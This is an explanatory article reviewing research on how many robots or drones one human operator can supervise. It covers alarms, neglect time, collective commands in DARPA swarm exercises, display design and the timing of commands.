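If most waiting happens because the operator has not noticed a problem, an alarm should remove much of it. Software might also shorten the queue by choosing which robot the operator should help next. *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, a 2014 paper by Lewis, Chien and colleagues from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, tested both ideas in a simulated search of an office building. The robots followed set routes while participants watched the robots' video for victims, marked each victim on a map, and took over any robot that failed.

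In the first experiment, 30 people each controlled six robots in three 15-minute sessions. One session had no alarms, so participants had to spot failures on the map or in the video. In another, a panel listed every failed robot. In the third, the panel showed one failure at a time, in the order they occurred, and participants had to deal with it or give up on the robot before seeing the next.

All the failures were equally hard to fix, so the order should not have mattered. If software can direct attention without burdening the operator, the single alarm should have worked as well as the full list.

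The full list did reduce delays. Across all six robots, the total time between a failure and the participant selecting the robot was 1,210 seconds without alarms, 1,120 with single alarms and 933 with the full list. Only the full list was significantly better than no alarms. The full list also shortened the delay before participants selected a robot with a victim in view, from 1,559 seconds to 1,303, while single alarms hardly changed it.

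Even the full list reduced the delay in reaching failed robots by less than a quarter. An operator alerted to a failed robot may be in the middle of marking a victim, so the robot waits in a queue. With the full list, participants also took longer to mark a victim after selecting a robot (17.6 seconds, compared with 14.9 without alarms), possibly because they knew less about where that robot was. Overall, participants found about as many victims, covered about as much ground and reported about the same workload with either kind of alarm as without.

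The second experiment tested directed attention in conditions where it was more likely to help. Another 30 people controlled eight robots with four kinds of failure, some of which took longer to fix than others. When repair times differ, doing the shortest job first gets the most jobs done in a given time. Suppose one robot needs 10 seconds of work and another needs 60. If the operator starts with the short job, the robots are out of action for 10 and 70 seconds, a total of 80. If the operator starts with the long job, they are out of action for 60 and 70 seconds, a total of 130.

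Lewis and colleagues compared three panels. One showed only the failure with the shortest expected repair, another showed only the oldest failure, and the third listed every failure and let the participant choose. The first panel should have produced the best results, unless participants with the full list were already choosing the shortest repair.

Participants found about the same number of victims with all three panels, and the distance travelled and the time taken to respond to failures were also similar. Those who chose which failure to handle marked victims faster than those who had to take the oldest first, and made fewer false marks (1.1 on average, compared with 2). But they missed the most victims that had appeared on video (15, compared with 13 for shortest-job-first and 11 for oldest-first).

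Lewis and colleagues suggest that operators may find it easier to switch between robots when they choose when to switch. An operator who picks the next robot can finish a thought first, or go to a robot in a familiar part of the building. The experiments did not test this explanation directly, but they suggest that a scheduling rule that is optimal for machines can lose its advantage when the worker is a person in the middle of another task.

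### What the robot can do and what the operator expects

How long a robot waits also depends on when the operator plans to return to it. In their 2025 model, Perkins and colleagues split neglect time into the time a robot can work by itself and the time the operator thinks it can.

The robot's ability sets an upper bound on fan-out, called the potential fan-out. The actual fan-out is lower if the operator misjudges the robot, and it falls further as the gap between the two times grows.

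Misjudging how long a drone can be left alone causes problems in either direction. The drones in the earlier example can search alone for 120 seconds and have a potential fan-out of five. If an operator expects trouble after 60 seconds and returns to each drone then, each one takes up 30 of every 90 seconds, and the operator has time for only three.

If an operator expects the drones to last 180 seconds but each stops after 120, each drone waits for 60 seconds. In a team of five, an average of only about 3.6 drones would be in use at any time.

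The overconfident operator can also mislead a researcher who measures neglect time as the gap between the operator's visits. The researcher would record 180 seconds, and the basic equation would then give a fan-out of seven for drones that can support only five. The prediction would rise further if the operator stayed away longer.

The group built a computer game based on an escape room to test models of this kind. The player directs a team of robots one at a time to find coloured letters, which serve as keys, and carry them to locks. With each instruction, the player estimates how long the robot will be able to work alone. The game then hides the robot's real movements and shows only its projected path and a countdown, both based on the player's estimate. The software can calculate the robot's true working time from its speed and the distance. It also records how many robots are active each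 second, which is the measured fan-out.

Perkins and colleagues found that the two most widely used older models both overestimated fan-out, and that the new model was more accurate. This supports Cummings and Mitchell's criticism of the basic equation, but for a partly different reason. A drone can lose time because the operator misjudged when it would need help, even if the operator returns to it exactly as planned.

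The game's design probably makes the operator's estimates matter more than they would in a real control room. Players could not watch the robots continuously and had to rely on their estimates, whereas a drone operator might see on the map that an aircraft had stopped. The game also counts any activity as useful, so a robot carrying the wrong key to a lock raises the measured fan-out.

*Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) repeated the comparison in a new, less predictable setting, and the new model was again more accurate than the two older ones. The setting was probably the group's second escape room, which has walls, moving traffic and keys whose colours stay hidden until a robot finds them. The robots there can plan their own routes, search rooms and work through a list of tasks, and in some trials they message the player about problems.

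These additions make a robot's true working time harder to determine. If the player interrupts a robot, the software estimates how long it would have kept going, assuming that it would not have needed another route. Heavy traffic can make that assumption wrong. After correcting for measurement error, the follow-up study found that the new model's predictions were bounded, while the older models' predictions were not.

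In a 2025 dissertation that covers three experiments and extends the model to group commands, Perkins concludes that capacity depends on how well the operator's habits match the robots' abilities, not on autonomy alone. The basic equation allows 41 drones if each can search for 1,200 seconds, but an operator who still checks each one every 120 seconds can manage only five.

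## What changes when one command goes to the whole swarm?

A collective command divides the time of one interaction among many drones. If forty drones share a single 30-second command, each takes up three-quarters of a second of the operator's time. With the earlier neglect time of 120 seconds, the basic equation then gives a limit of 161 drones. If four hundred drones share the command, the limit becomes 1,601. The calculated limit is always about four times the number of drones the operator already commands, so the equation no longer restricts swarm size for this kind of work.

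Operators do other kinds of work too, and some of it still grows with every drone.

### Three classes of effort

Computer scientists rate a procedure by how fast its running time grows as the input gets larger, because a method that copes with ten items may be hopeless with a thousand. In 2006 Lewis, Wang and Scerri applied the idea to the effort of commanding robots. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, an undated paper from about 2012, set out three classes of effort, where n is the number of robots:

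- O(1), or constant effort. Drawing a search area on a map is the same act for five robots as for five hundred.
- O(n), or effort in proportion to the number of robots. Examples are setting each drone's waypoints, approving targets and identifying victims.
- O(>n), or effort that grows faster than the number of robots. Their example is two robots pushing a box. When one pushes its corner, the box turns, so the operator has to move the other robot to straighten it, and then the first needs attention again.

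The notation describes how a task's length grows with the size of the swarm, so an O(1) task can still be long. Drawing a search plan is O(1) if it takes an hour for a swarm of any size.

A second operator can take half of O(n) work, because what one robot needs does not depend on the others. O(>n) work is much harder to share. In Sycara and Lewis's example of a synchronised attack, the operator coordinates the waypoints of several drones, and delaying one drone means adjusting the rest, whoever is in charge of them. Earlier experiments had suggested that such work is extremely difficult even with a few robots, so Sycara and Lewis concentrated on the other two classes.

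*Human-Swarm Interaction*, a set of slides by Kolling from 2016 or later, reproduces a 2013 chart by Lewis that plots the three classes against a cognitive limit. The chart has no numbers, and Sycara and Lewis call the curves hypothesised. It can be used to sort tasks, but researchers still have to measure where a real operator reaches the limit.

Most missions mix the classes. In the search for the missing hiker, drawing the boundary is O(1) and judging whether each warm shape is a person is O(n). Getting three drones to the same spot at once from different sides could be O(>n) if the operator has to time it by hand. As the swarm grows, the task whose workload grows fastest eventually takes up most of the operator's time, even if it took little at first.

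### From a sketch to a hundred flight paths

RISE is a swarm system that the defence company Northrop Grumman built for OFFSET, DARPA's swarm programme. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes how RISE turns one instruction into tasks for many vehicles.

To scan a district from above, for example, the operator outlines it on a map and draws a circle beside it, the symbol for an overhead scan. The software recognises the symbol and takes the nearest outline as the area to scan. A small window lets the operator change the altitude, the spacing between waypoints and the number of vehicles, which is five by default.

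Planning software then divides the area into smaller regions and creates a job for each one. It sends the jobs out over the radio network, and each vehicle sends back a bid based mainly on its distance from the job, its battery and its health. The planner compares the bids and assigns the jobs. Each vehicle finds its own way around obstacles. The scan's symbol on the operator's map is blue while the work is under way, then turns green if it succeeds or red if it fails.

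After drawing the sketch, the operator has nothing more to do and doesn't need to know which drone was nearest or had the fullest battery. Running the auction on one central computer makes it clear which vehicle will do what and keeps radio traffic down. But the operator cannot command the swarm if that computer fails, and cannot command any vehicle that has lost contact with it.

Operators can also link commands so that one starts when another succeeds. If a command fails, everything that depends on it fails too, unless the operator has built in an alternative.

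In a November 2021 exercise at Fort Campbell, the operator's opening plan for one mission sent out every available vehicle using nine commands and fourteen sketched areas, routes and points. Three of the commands were timers. The others sent fixed-wing aircraft to scan from high up, quadcopters to scan three areas a minute later, and ground robots to two positions a minute after that.

The operator entered the plan before the mission and had to draw no-go zones by hand around trees missing from the software's map. Some of the interaction time therefore moved into preparation, which saves time during the mission as long as the plan still works once the mission is under way.

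By the end of the two-week exercise, one operator was commanding 174 vehicles at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. This is good evidence that the work of giving commands can stay small as a swarm grows. It is weaker evidence about the operator's total effort, because the team did not measure workload and the operator was an expert on the system. The team left a full user study for later.

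The operator also had help from other people, who did much of the work that grows with the number of vehicles. A swarm commander set the plan and changed it during the mission, but did not command vehicles directly. A "health engineer" watched the network and individual vehicles, and could take over a faulty one at the operator's request. A field operations officer and eight or nine support staff handled deployment, recovery, repairs and safety.

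### A command with no number in it

A RISE operator can specify how many vehicles a scan should use. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2022) describes drawn commands that don't specify a number, so that the same drawing would work for a swarm of any size.

The operator paints a map on a touchscreen, marking areas to explore in blue and areas to avoid in green. The software gives blue areas a value of 1, green areas 0 and everything else 0.5, then scales these values into a distribution over the map. The robots try to divide their time in the same proportions. If one patch holds three-quarters of the distribution and another holds the rest, a swarm of eight will have on average six robots in the first patch and two in the second, while a swarm of forty will have thirty and ten.

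To compare the drawing with the robots' movements, the software breaks both down into the same set of wave patterns, from broad to fine. It then calculates:

E = q × Σ Λₖ (cₖ − φₖ)²

Here φₖ is how strongly pattern k appears in the drawing, and cₖ is how strongly it appears in the places where the robots have spent their time, averaged over the whole swarm. The weights Λₖ make broad patterns count for more than fine detail, and q is a scaling factor. E is zero when cₖ and φₖ match for every pattern. Each robot shares its own contribution to cₖ and chooses movements that reduce E.

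Because cₖ is an average, adding robots doesn't change the drawing or the size of each robot's calculation. The swarm doesn't need an auction to assign jobs, because no robot has a job of its own. If some robots fail, the average shifts and the others move to correct it.

Meyer and colleagues sent the same drawing, with two areas to explore and two to avoid, to simulated swarms of 10, 25 and 50 ground robots. All three swarms matched the drawing after about 20 minutes. In another simulation, 25 of 50 robots failed partway through, and the rest spread out again without a new command. A field test in December 2019 began with only four rovers and continued with two after hardware problems.

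These tests show that one command can work for swarms of different sizes, but Meyer and colleagues did not measure workload, so the operator's effort may still vary with swarm size. The operator also has to follow the swarm's progress on a map or graph to judge when it has finished, and then decide what to draw next.

### Groups, faults and judgements

The touchscreen system controls the swarm as a single unit. To give parts of the swarm different instructions, the operator opens a separate copy of the interface for each part. Kolling writes that splitting a swarm into k groups turns O(1) control into O(k), because each group then acts like one robot in an ordinary multi-robot team. The fan-out equation then applies again, with groups in place of drones.

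The number of groups does not have to rise with the number of drones, since four groups of ten can become four groups of a hundred. But an organisation that buys more drones will probably want to do more things with them, which may require more groups. If the groups also have to time their movements to one another, the operator may face the same coordination problem as someone directing four robots to push a box.

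The number of faults grows more directly with the size of the swarm, since every vehicle has its own motors, sensors and battery. At Fort Campbell, most tasks that failed in the RISE system did so because vehicles could not determine their position accurately or find their way. Other vehicles then had to take over the failed tasks, or the swarm commander had to rethink the plan. The ground robots could not steer precisely enough to enter buildings, so the team took part mainly in the opening reconnaissance phase. At times the operator had no collective command that would help, and vehicles stood idle. The figure of 174 vehicles therefore comes mostly from scanning and surveillance, which suit collective command well.

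Better software can handle some of these events before they reach the operator. During the exercise, the team decided that drones with low batteries should land near a common recovery point. Programmers rewrote the landing routine and tested it in simulation within two hours, and more than seventy aircraft used it the same day. With the new routine, the operator marks one point on the map, and each drone finds its own place to land.

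Decisions that only a person may take are harder to remove. A larger swarm sees more, so there is more to judge. In one RISE mission, 100 vehicles detected about 600 objects in the first 20 minutes. The objects were printed tags standing in for people, bombs and other items, and software on the vehicles could read them. If a person had needed ten seconds to confirm each one, the work would have taken 100 minutes, enough to occupy five people for the full 20.

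The number of things to find depends on the area rather than the size of the swarm, so these decisions do not increase indefinitely as the swarm grows. But a larger swarm finds things sooner. In simulations by Meyer and colleagues, 50 robots detected more tags in 15 minutes than 25 or 10 did from the same drawing. An operator who had to check every detection would have given the same command in all three cases, but would have had the most detections to check with the largest swarm.

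### When drones block one another

A single drone's fault rate need not depend on how many others are flying, but how often its route is blocked does, because the other drones can get in its way.

In *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, Brown and Adams (2023) studied this problem in the other main system in DARPA's programme. CCAST also has one operator, the swarm commander. A common command sends five drones to inspect a building, four for the sides and one for the roof. A mission often begins with many of these commands at once, so dozens of drones take off together and each plans its own route.

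The first problem is finding enough room to launch. The team planned for 240 vehicles at Fort Campbell, but their satellite positioning could be wrong by up to five metres, so they could not stand close together. At the minimum safe distances, the expected launch zone had room for 192 drones and 14 ground robots, 34 vehicles fewer than planned. The site originally chosen for the exercise would have held only 130 vehicles. Earlier exercises had also shown that avoiding congestion often required twice the minimum spacing.

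When a CCAST drone cannot find a clear route, it marks itself as blocked, hovers and keeps looking. It resets the search after ten seconds, and after three resets it restarts the entire planning process. This continues until a route opens or the battery runs low. If the battery runs low, the drone flies home, perhaps without having inspected anything. The returning drone and any drone that takes off to replace it add to the traffic over the launch zone.

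The commander can intervene in two ways. A "nudge" makes the drone change altitude slightly, which may open a route. The commander can also stop the drone's task and either send it home or give it a new one. Both interventions act on a single drone, so the commander's work goes from O(1) back to O(n). They could also make things worse for a neighbouring drone. Kolling similarly notes that in multi-robot systems in general, an operator who takes control of one robot can disturb the automatic coordination of the rest.

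Blockages may well grow faster than the swarm. Ten drones form 45 pairs that could get in each other's way, and a hundred drones form 4,950. Most pairs will never meet, but in a fixed area each drone is more likely to have a conflict as the swarm grows. Brown and Adams cite a 2002 study by Lerman and Galstyan in which adding robots increased the swarm's total work but reduced the work each robot did, until adding more reduced the total too.

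Planning can prevent some blockages. Brown and Adams tested whether spacing drones farther apart at launch and sending them in more waves would reduce the number and length of blockages. In 800 simulated trials based on the original site, they sent 60 drones to inspect twelve buildings. The drones started two to five metres apart and left all at once or in two, three, four or six waves, with 90 seconds between waves. Using waves may not always help, because a late wave can run into drones coming home from an early one.

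The simulated commander never nudged or stopped a drone, so the trials were designed to measure how much the drones obstructed one another, not how much work they made for a person. The trials also could not show how quickly blockages increase with swarm size, because every trial used 60 drones.

A swarm depends heavily on automation for routine events such as low batteries. CCAST's drones can fly for 10 to 20 minutes, so keeping a hundred in the air would mean 300 to 600 low batteries an hour, far more than one person could deal with individually. The drones return by themselves and can hand their tasks to replacements, but people on the ground still change every battery.

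### A budget for one hour of attention

A simple budget with invented numbers illustrates how commands and exceptions compete for the operator's time.

If a command takes 30 seconds and the operator has to give a new one every five minutes, commanding takes six minutes an hour for each drone commanded separately, or six minutes in total for a group commanded together. If each drone also causes one exception every two hours, and an exception takes 30 seconds to resolve, exceptions add 15 seconds an hour for every drone in either case.

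If the operator commands every drone singly, each one takes 6.25 minutes an hour, and 9.6 drones fill the hour. If the operator divides the swarm into four groups, the commands take 24 minutes. The remaining 36 minutes are enough for the exceptions from 144 drones. In general:

number of drones = (60 − 6 × number of groups) ÷ minutes of exceptions per drone per hour

| What the operator commands | Minutes an hour spent on commands | Drones that fill the hour | Drones if exceptions are half as frequent |
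|---|---|---|---|
| Each drone singly | 57.6 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| Eight groups | 48 | 48 | 96 |
| Four groups | 24 | 144 | 288 |
| One group | 6 | 216 | 432 |

In this example, collective command raises the limit fifteenfold, from 9.6 drones to 144. It also makes the limit depend more on the drones' reliability. Making the drones twice as reliable hardly helps an operator who commands them one at a time, because exceptions are not the main part of the workload. For an operator with four groups, it doubles the limit from 144 to 288. Merging the four groups into one, without improving reliability, raises the limit by only half, to 216.

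Having many groups sharply limits how many drones one operator can command. With eight groups, the operator has time for only 48 drones, and with ten, the commands alone fill the hour.

If the operator commanded 500 drones in four groups, they would have only about 4.3 seconds an hour for each drone's exceptions. At 30 seconds per exception, each drone could need help no more than about once every seven hours.

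The budget assumes that each drone's exception rate stays the same as the swarm grows, but the CCAST work gives reason to doubt this. If the rate instead rises in proportion to the number of drones sharing the airspace, and each drone has one exception every two hours in a swarm of 50, an operator with four groups has a full hour of work at about 85 drones instead of 144. Halving the exception rate then raises the limit only to 120, rather than doubling it, because the extra drones create more conflicts.

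If Olsen and Goodrich are right that a robot's situation gets harder to understand as the team grows, 30 seconds per exception may also be too low for a large swarm.

### Why queues form before the hour is full

In the budget, 144 drones keep the operator busy for exactly 60 minutes an hour. Requests arrive unevenly, so queues form even with smaller teams, when the operator has time to spare. With 144 drones there is no spare time, so the backlog from each busy spell never clears.

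Standard queueing theory gives a rough estimate of the waits. Suppose that the operator has four groups, that commands and exceptions arrive at random, and that each takes exactly 30 seconds to handle. With 72 drones, the operator is busy 70% of the time and a request waits 35 seconds on average. With 120 drones, the operator is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is two and a quarter minutes. With 136 drones, the average wait is more than seven minutes, although the operator still has two minutes an hour free.

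Under the rule that operators should be busy no more than 70% of the time, one operator in this example can command 72 drones, half as many as the budget allows.

Real waits could be shorter, because an operator can space out the group commands so that fewer collide. They could also be longer, because exceptions are likely to arrive in bursts when a gust of wind or a radio failure affects many drones together. If ten drones are blocked at the same time, they need five minutes of attention, and the last one waits four and a half minutes. During those five minutes, all four groups will also need new commands. For a drone that can fly for 10 to 20 minutes, that wait uses up roughly a quarter to a half of the flight.

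The operator also has to choose whether to deal with a single drone or a group first. In a swarm of 144 drones divided into four equal groups, an idle group of 36 loses 18 minutes of combined flying time if it waits while the operator spends 30 seconds on one blocked drone. Larger groups lose more time, so the case for putting the group first is stronger. It usually makes sense to command the group and leave the single drone hovering, unless that drone is in danger or might hurt someone.

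Operators can exceed the limit by giving each robot less attention and accepting worse results. Sycara and Lewis note that in experiments, performance per robot fell smoothly as teams grew, with no sharp drop at the calculated fan-out. A CCAST drone that never gets help eventually flies home, so ignoring it may mean only that a wall goes uninspected.

### The cost of commanding groups

Besides leaving exceptions behind, group commands make individual robots harder to monitor and redirect. In the 2025 dissertation that extended the fan-out model to groups, Perkins found that commanding groups is necessary for high performance at large scale, but that it reduces observability (how well the operator can tell what an individual robot is doing) and directability (how well the operator can change it). Perkins reports that this trade-off can be measured, and that the extended model accurately predicts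 performance whether operators command robots singly or in groups.

The trade-off matters most when a single drone has a problem. An operator who has commanded a group of 36 for an hour may know that the group is searching the eastern slope, but not which drone is beside the power line or how to move it without moving the others. Such problems can then take longer to resolve, which offsets the time saved by sending fewer commands.

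In the *Fluidic Body* experiment (Eguchi, Yoshida and colleagues, November 2026), a person steers a swarm of small tabletop robots with one hand, and the robots fill the area under the hand's outline like a liquid. Opening the hand makes the swarm soft, so that it flows around obstacles, and closing the hand makes the swarm stiff enough to push an object.

Seventeen people tried the fluid controller and a standard controller in virtual reality. Both followed the user's hand, but the standard controller steered each robot around obstacles separately. In the hardest task, participants had to get the swarm past obstacles and push an object to a goal. All 17 succeeded with the fluid controller, averaging 38.5 seconds. Only eight succeeded with the standard controller, and those eight averaged 76.9 seconds.

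Participants commanded the swarm as a whole with both controllers. With the standard controller, reported workload was roughly twice as high on this task as on the easier ones, while with the fluid controller it stayed about the same. The difference arose largely because robots under the standard controller could not keep together by themselves. Some caught on obstacles and fell behind, and participants began watching individual robots instead of the goal. Some participants moved their hand to bring the stragglers back, which pushed other robots further out of place.

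Participants could switch the fluid controller between soft and stiff but could not adjust the standard controller. Eguchi and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the fluid controller's advantage, so the comparison does not prove that imitating a liquid is the best way to keep a swarm together.

They expect the user's hand to do the same work however many robots there are, but they think a larger swarm gives the user more to keep track of. They tested neither expectation. Every evaluation used a fixed number of robots, 16 in the technical tests, and measuring how effort changes with swarm size would have required a larger fleet than they had.

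## Can one person judge and steer the state of a large swarm?

The one-hour budget for an operator with four groups allowed 30 seconds to give each command but no time to decide on it, which gave a limit of 144 drones. If the operator also studies a group for 10 seconds before each 30-second command, the limit falls to 112 drones. With 30 seconds of study, it falls to 48.

To control a swarm, an operator has to give it commands, observe what it is doing, and predict reasonably well what it will do next, as Kolling and colleagues explain in their 2015 survey. Suppose few of the drones searching for the hiker are over the eastern slope. The operator should leave them alone if they are still spreading out, but waiting wastes battery if the wind is holding them back.

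Predicting a swarm's movement is hard because in many swarms nobody specifies how the whole group moves. Its movement results from each robot following rules about its neighbours. Kolling and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw a simulated swarm scattered among obstacles and had to order it either to spread out or to gather, whichever would cover more ground. People started out only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, with 60% of their choices correct, and improved to 80% over 50 trials.

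### What a summary leaves out

In swarm research, state estimation means working out what a swarm is doing from the information that reaches the operator. A hundred drones can each report a position, heading, battery level and task. Nobody can follow all of that at once, so many displays summarise it. They may show the swarm's centre and spread, the share of drones doing each task, or the share of the area covered.

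A summary of a swarm's state can be enough to steer it if the swarm moves as one body. Kolling and colleagues describe a study in which some operators saw the position of every robot, some saw only the swarm's centre and average heading, and some received the position of one robot at a time. Those who saw the centre and heading did about as well as those who saw every robot's position.

But very different swarms can have the same averages. Suppose 100 drones have split into two tight groups of 50 that are 800 metres apart. The centre of the swarm is halfway between them, where there are no drones, and the average distance from the centre is 400 metres. A ring of drones around the same point with a radius of 400 metres has the same averages, but it covers different ground and needs different commands.

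Averages are even worse at revealing a single fault. If one drone in a tight group of 100 strays a kilometre from the others, the group's average position moves by only ten metres. An operator who notices the shift still has to find out which drone has strayed and whether its battery, navigation or radio is the cause.

### Icons, heat maps and dots

*Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared a display of individual drones with a more abstract one. Julie Adams co-wrote both this paper and the later study of congestion in the CCAST swarm.

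Each participant supervised four swarms of 200 simulated drones. Every swarm had to find the most valuable site within 500 metres, move there, and then repeat the search from there. The drones chose much as honeybees choose a nest, by inspecting sites and recruiting others to the ones they favoured. The participant could send more drones to investigate a site or tell the swarm to abandon it. Once 30% of a swarm's drones supported a site, the participant could order the move.

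Half of the 56 participants saw every drone as a coloured dot. The others saw one icon for each swarm, divided into four parts that brightened as more drones entered each stage of the decision. Both groups could open small windows with exact numbers.

| | Every drone shown | One icon per swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the swarms answered correctly | 65.3% | 89.9% |
| Best site chosen | 75.0% | 88.4% |
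| Best site chosen in simulations without an operator | 73.7% | 74.6% |
| Average time per decision with an operator | 4.32 minutes | 3.97 minutes |

Operators who saw 800 dots chose the best site hardly more often than the swarms did alone, but they sped up the decisions. Operators who saw the icons improved the choices considerably.

The icons may not account for all of the advantage, because the two groups took part in separate studies at different universities and may have differed in other ways. Two-thirds of the questions relied on numbers in the extra windows, and people with the icon display depended on those windows more. They also rated the task as more mentally demanding, though their overall workload score was lower. They told swarms to abandon the best site more often. Roundtree and colleagues found that neither display was clearly more usable.

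The simulation also gave a small example of a summary hiding a fault. When a swarm moved to a new base, it sometimes left a few drones behind. These drones never received the order to abandon a site, so the count of drones supporting that site could stay above zero. Roundtree and colleagues suspect that operators then repeated the order to bring the count down to zero, although one order was enough. The count was accurate but did not show that the remaining supporters had been left behind.

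One of their suggestions is to show zero support as soon as the operator gives the order. That would prevent the repeated commands, but with real aircraft it would also remove a clue that some drones are missing.

Earlier comparisons reviewed by Roundtree and colleagues gave conflicting results. Abstract displays did worse when people had to guide a swarm to a place or keep it away from one, but as well or better when people had to recognise a swarm's structure or work with a varying radio connection. The best display probably depends on the operator's decision, since choosing between sites requires totals, while getting a swarm through a gap requires knowing where its edges are. The display's value may also depend on how the swarm makes decisions, so *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) examined the two displays with two decision algorithms.

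In *Designing a User-Centered Interaction Interface for Human–Swarm Teaming*, Divband Soorati, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed 100 participants a 35-second video of 50 drones as black dots and another as a heat map, in which colour shows how densely the drones are packed, and asked which display they would want. For a larger swarm, 79 preferred the heat map, and 72 preferred it when time was short. For detecting errors, 74 preferred the dots.

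These opinions come from watching videos, and nobody controlled a drone or had to find a fault. The preference for dots still makes sense, because a heat map shows broken and working drones in the same colour. Divband Soorati and colleagues suggest using the heat map as the main display and adding individual drones for diagnosis.

They then built a system in which the operator steers the swarm by editing a heat map. The map shows how confident the swarm is in its information about each area. If the operator lowers the confidence for one area, drones go there to look again. The operator exchanges maps only with nearby drones, which pass them on when they meet others. This reduces radio traffic, but the operator's information about distant areas is relayed through other drones and may be out of date.

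Displaying detailed explanations of why drones are acting as they are tends to overload people and leave them with a poorer understanding of the situation, according to *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021).

A more recent experiment measured how well people could steer a swarm while seeing every robot. In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), 31 people used a tablet to guide 20 simulated robots to a target. The robots could not detect hazards such as a spreading fire, so participants marked squares on the map for them to avoid. Participants could also swipe the screen to push a cluster of robots in one direction. The tablet showed trapped robots in yellow and disabled ones in light blue, so participants could spot them without checking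 each robot.

At least one robot got close to the target in 98% of the tasks, but more than half of the robots reached it in only about 67%. Wattearachchi and colleagues did not test a second display, so the results do not show whether a summary display would have worked better. They left out a way to select a single robot, even with only 20 in the swarm, because robots that are close together are hard to tap.

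### When a second command comes too soon

A good display shows the operator what the swarm is doing now, but the operator also has to judge when to give the next command. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues studied this timing in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), using 40 simulated robots with poor compasses.

Suppose the operator orders these robots north. Each robot's estimate of north is off by a different amount, so they set off in widely different directions. Every two seconds, each robot turns to the average of its own heading and its neighbours' headings. After several rounds, all the robots still in contact are moving in the same direction.

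The operator would have better control by waiting for the robots to agree before ordering a turn to the east. If the order comes sooner, each robot applies its own compass error again, and the swarm, already spread out, fans out further. A robot more than four metres from its nearest neighbour can no longer sense it, so the swarm may break into separate groups.

Neglect benevolence means that a swarm may respond better if the operator waits before giving the next command. A swarm that is still settling improves for a while without attention, and intervening too soon can do harm. By contrast, a drone with low neglect tolerance soon gets worse without attention, so the operator should return to it quickly.

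A swarm may need 90 seconds to settle after a command and then work well for five minutes before it runs out of ground to search. The operator can use those 90 seconds to give three other groups a 30-second command each, so the wait need not reduce the number of drones one person can handle. But if a drone spots the hiker after 20 seconds, the operator must either act at once with a disorganised swarm or wait more than a minute for it to settle.

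In Walker and colleagues' experiment, 21 people steered the swarm around an open area to find 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at the same time, so keeping the swarm together mattered. In one session, commands took effect immediately. In another, signals were delayed by ten seconds in each direction, so the operator had to wait 20 seconds to see the result of a command.

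With the delay, people gave fewer heading commands (an average of 17.8, compared with 27.8), and the swarm stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues take this as evidence of neglect benevolence, because the delay made people wait and gave the robots time to agree. But people also found fewer targets with the delay (16.7, compared with 19.9). Because the delay also made their information out of date, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of waiting. Kolling and colleagues later cited the experiment as showing that frequent commands lowered performance, which is more than these averages support.

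Participants also had to choose between keeping the swarm together and steering it accurately. They could order the robots to close up or space out, but doing so disturbed the robots' agreement on a heading. Participants who gave this order after most heading commands covered more ground but went further off course than those who rarely gave it. Both groups found about the same number of targets.

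There is stronger evidence that an operator can do better by waiting than by giving a swarm a command as early as possible. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues proved that this happens in a class of linear systems, a simplified mathematical model of a swarm, and gave a method for calculating the best time (*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, 2014).

Suppose, for example, that a swarm is forming a line and the operator now wants a circle. If the operator gives the order at once, the circle might take 60 seconds. But on their way to the line, the drones may pass close to the positions they need for the circle. If the operator waits 15 seconds for that moment, the circle might take only 35 more seconds, for a total of 50.

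In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that people learned to approximate the best time to give a command to a swarm that had to change from one shape to another. A display that showed the quantities the robots were trying to agree on could improve their performance. Li, Nam and colleagues report in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms* that people in this kind of test almost always give the command too early.

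### Selecting groups and placing beacons

An operator often wants to redirect only part of a swarm. Kolling, Nunnally and Lewis (2012), in *Towards Human Control of Robot Swarms*, compared two ways of doing this. Kolling and others analysed the same experiment in a longer 2013 paper, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

With selection control, the operator drags a box around some robots and gives them a behaviour, such as stopping, spreading out or heading for a point. The robots keep that behaviour wherever they go. This method suits orders meant for a particular group. With beacon control, the operator places a virtual marker on the map, and any robot that comes within its range adopts the marker's behaviour. Beacons are better for orders tied to a place, such as following a safe route around a cliff.

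Thirty-two participants, mostly students, each used one of the two methods to control 50 to 200 simulated robots in five-minute missions. People with information appeared at random on the map, and the robots scored points by staying near them to collect the information, which gradually disappeared if uncollected. The robots also had to keep a chain of radio links to a base, because the operator could not see or command a robot outside the chain.

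The researchers compared the participants with a simple autonomous swarm. Its robots wandered at random until they sensed a person, then stayed until they had collected everything. The average scores with 100 robots were:

| Maps | Selection | Beacons | Simple autonomous swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five maps | 779 | 627 | 847 |
| The four maps with obstacles | 719 | 590 | 695 |

The autonomous swarm did best overall because it scored much higher on the open map. People who selected groups scored slightly higher than the autonomous swarm on maps with obstacles, but the 2013 analysis found no statistically significant difference on the three most complex maps.

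The 2013 paper compares operator-controlled swarms with robots that wandered without any commands. On the open map, the wandering robots collected 64% of the available information. Operators collected 49% with selection and 38% with beacons, so their commands reduced the amount collected on average. On a map with rooms and narrow corridors, the wandering robots collected 29%, while operators collected 35% with selection and 30% with beacons. On that map, operators could see where the robots were getting stuck and intervene.

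A more advanced autonomous swarm did better than both groups of people on every map. Its robots moved away from one another and from obstacles, and towards anyone they detected.

The contest was somewhat unfair because the programmers wrote the robots' rules for a task they knew in advance. An operator using beacons would have needed about 225 actions in five minutes to copy the simple autonomous swarm by hand, but participants with beacons gave 39 commands on average. The task required a quick response to each new person, which software can make for every robot at once. The results are weaker evidence of how well people can plan a search when software handles those responses.

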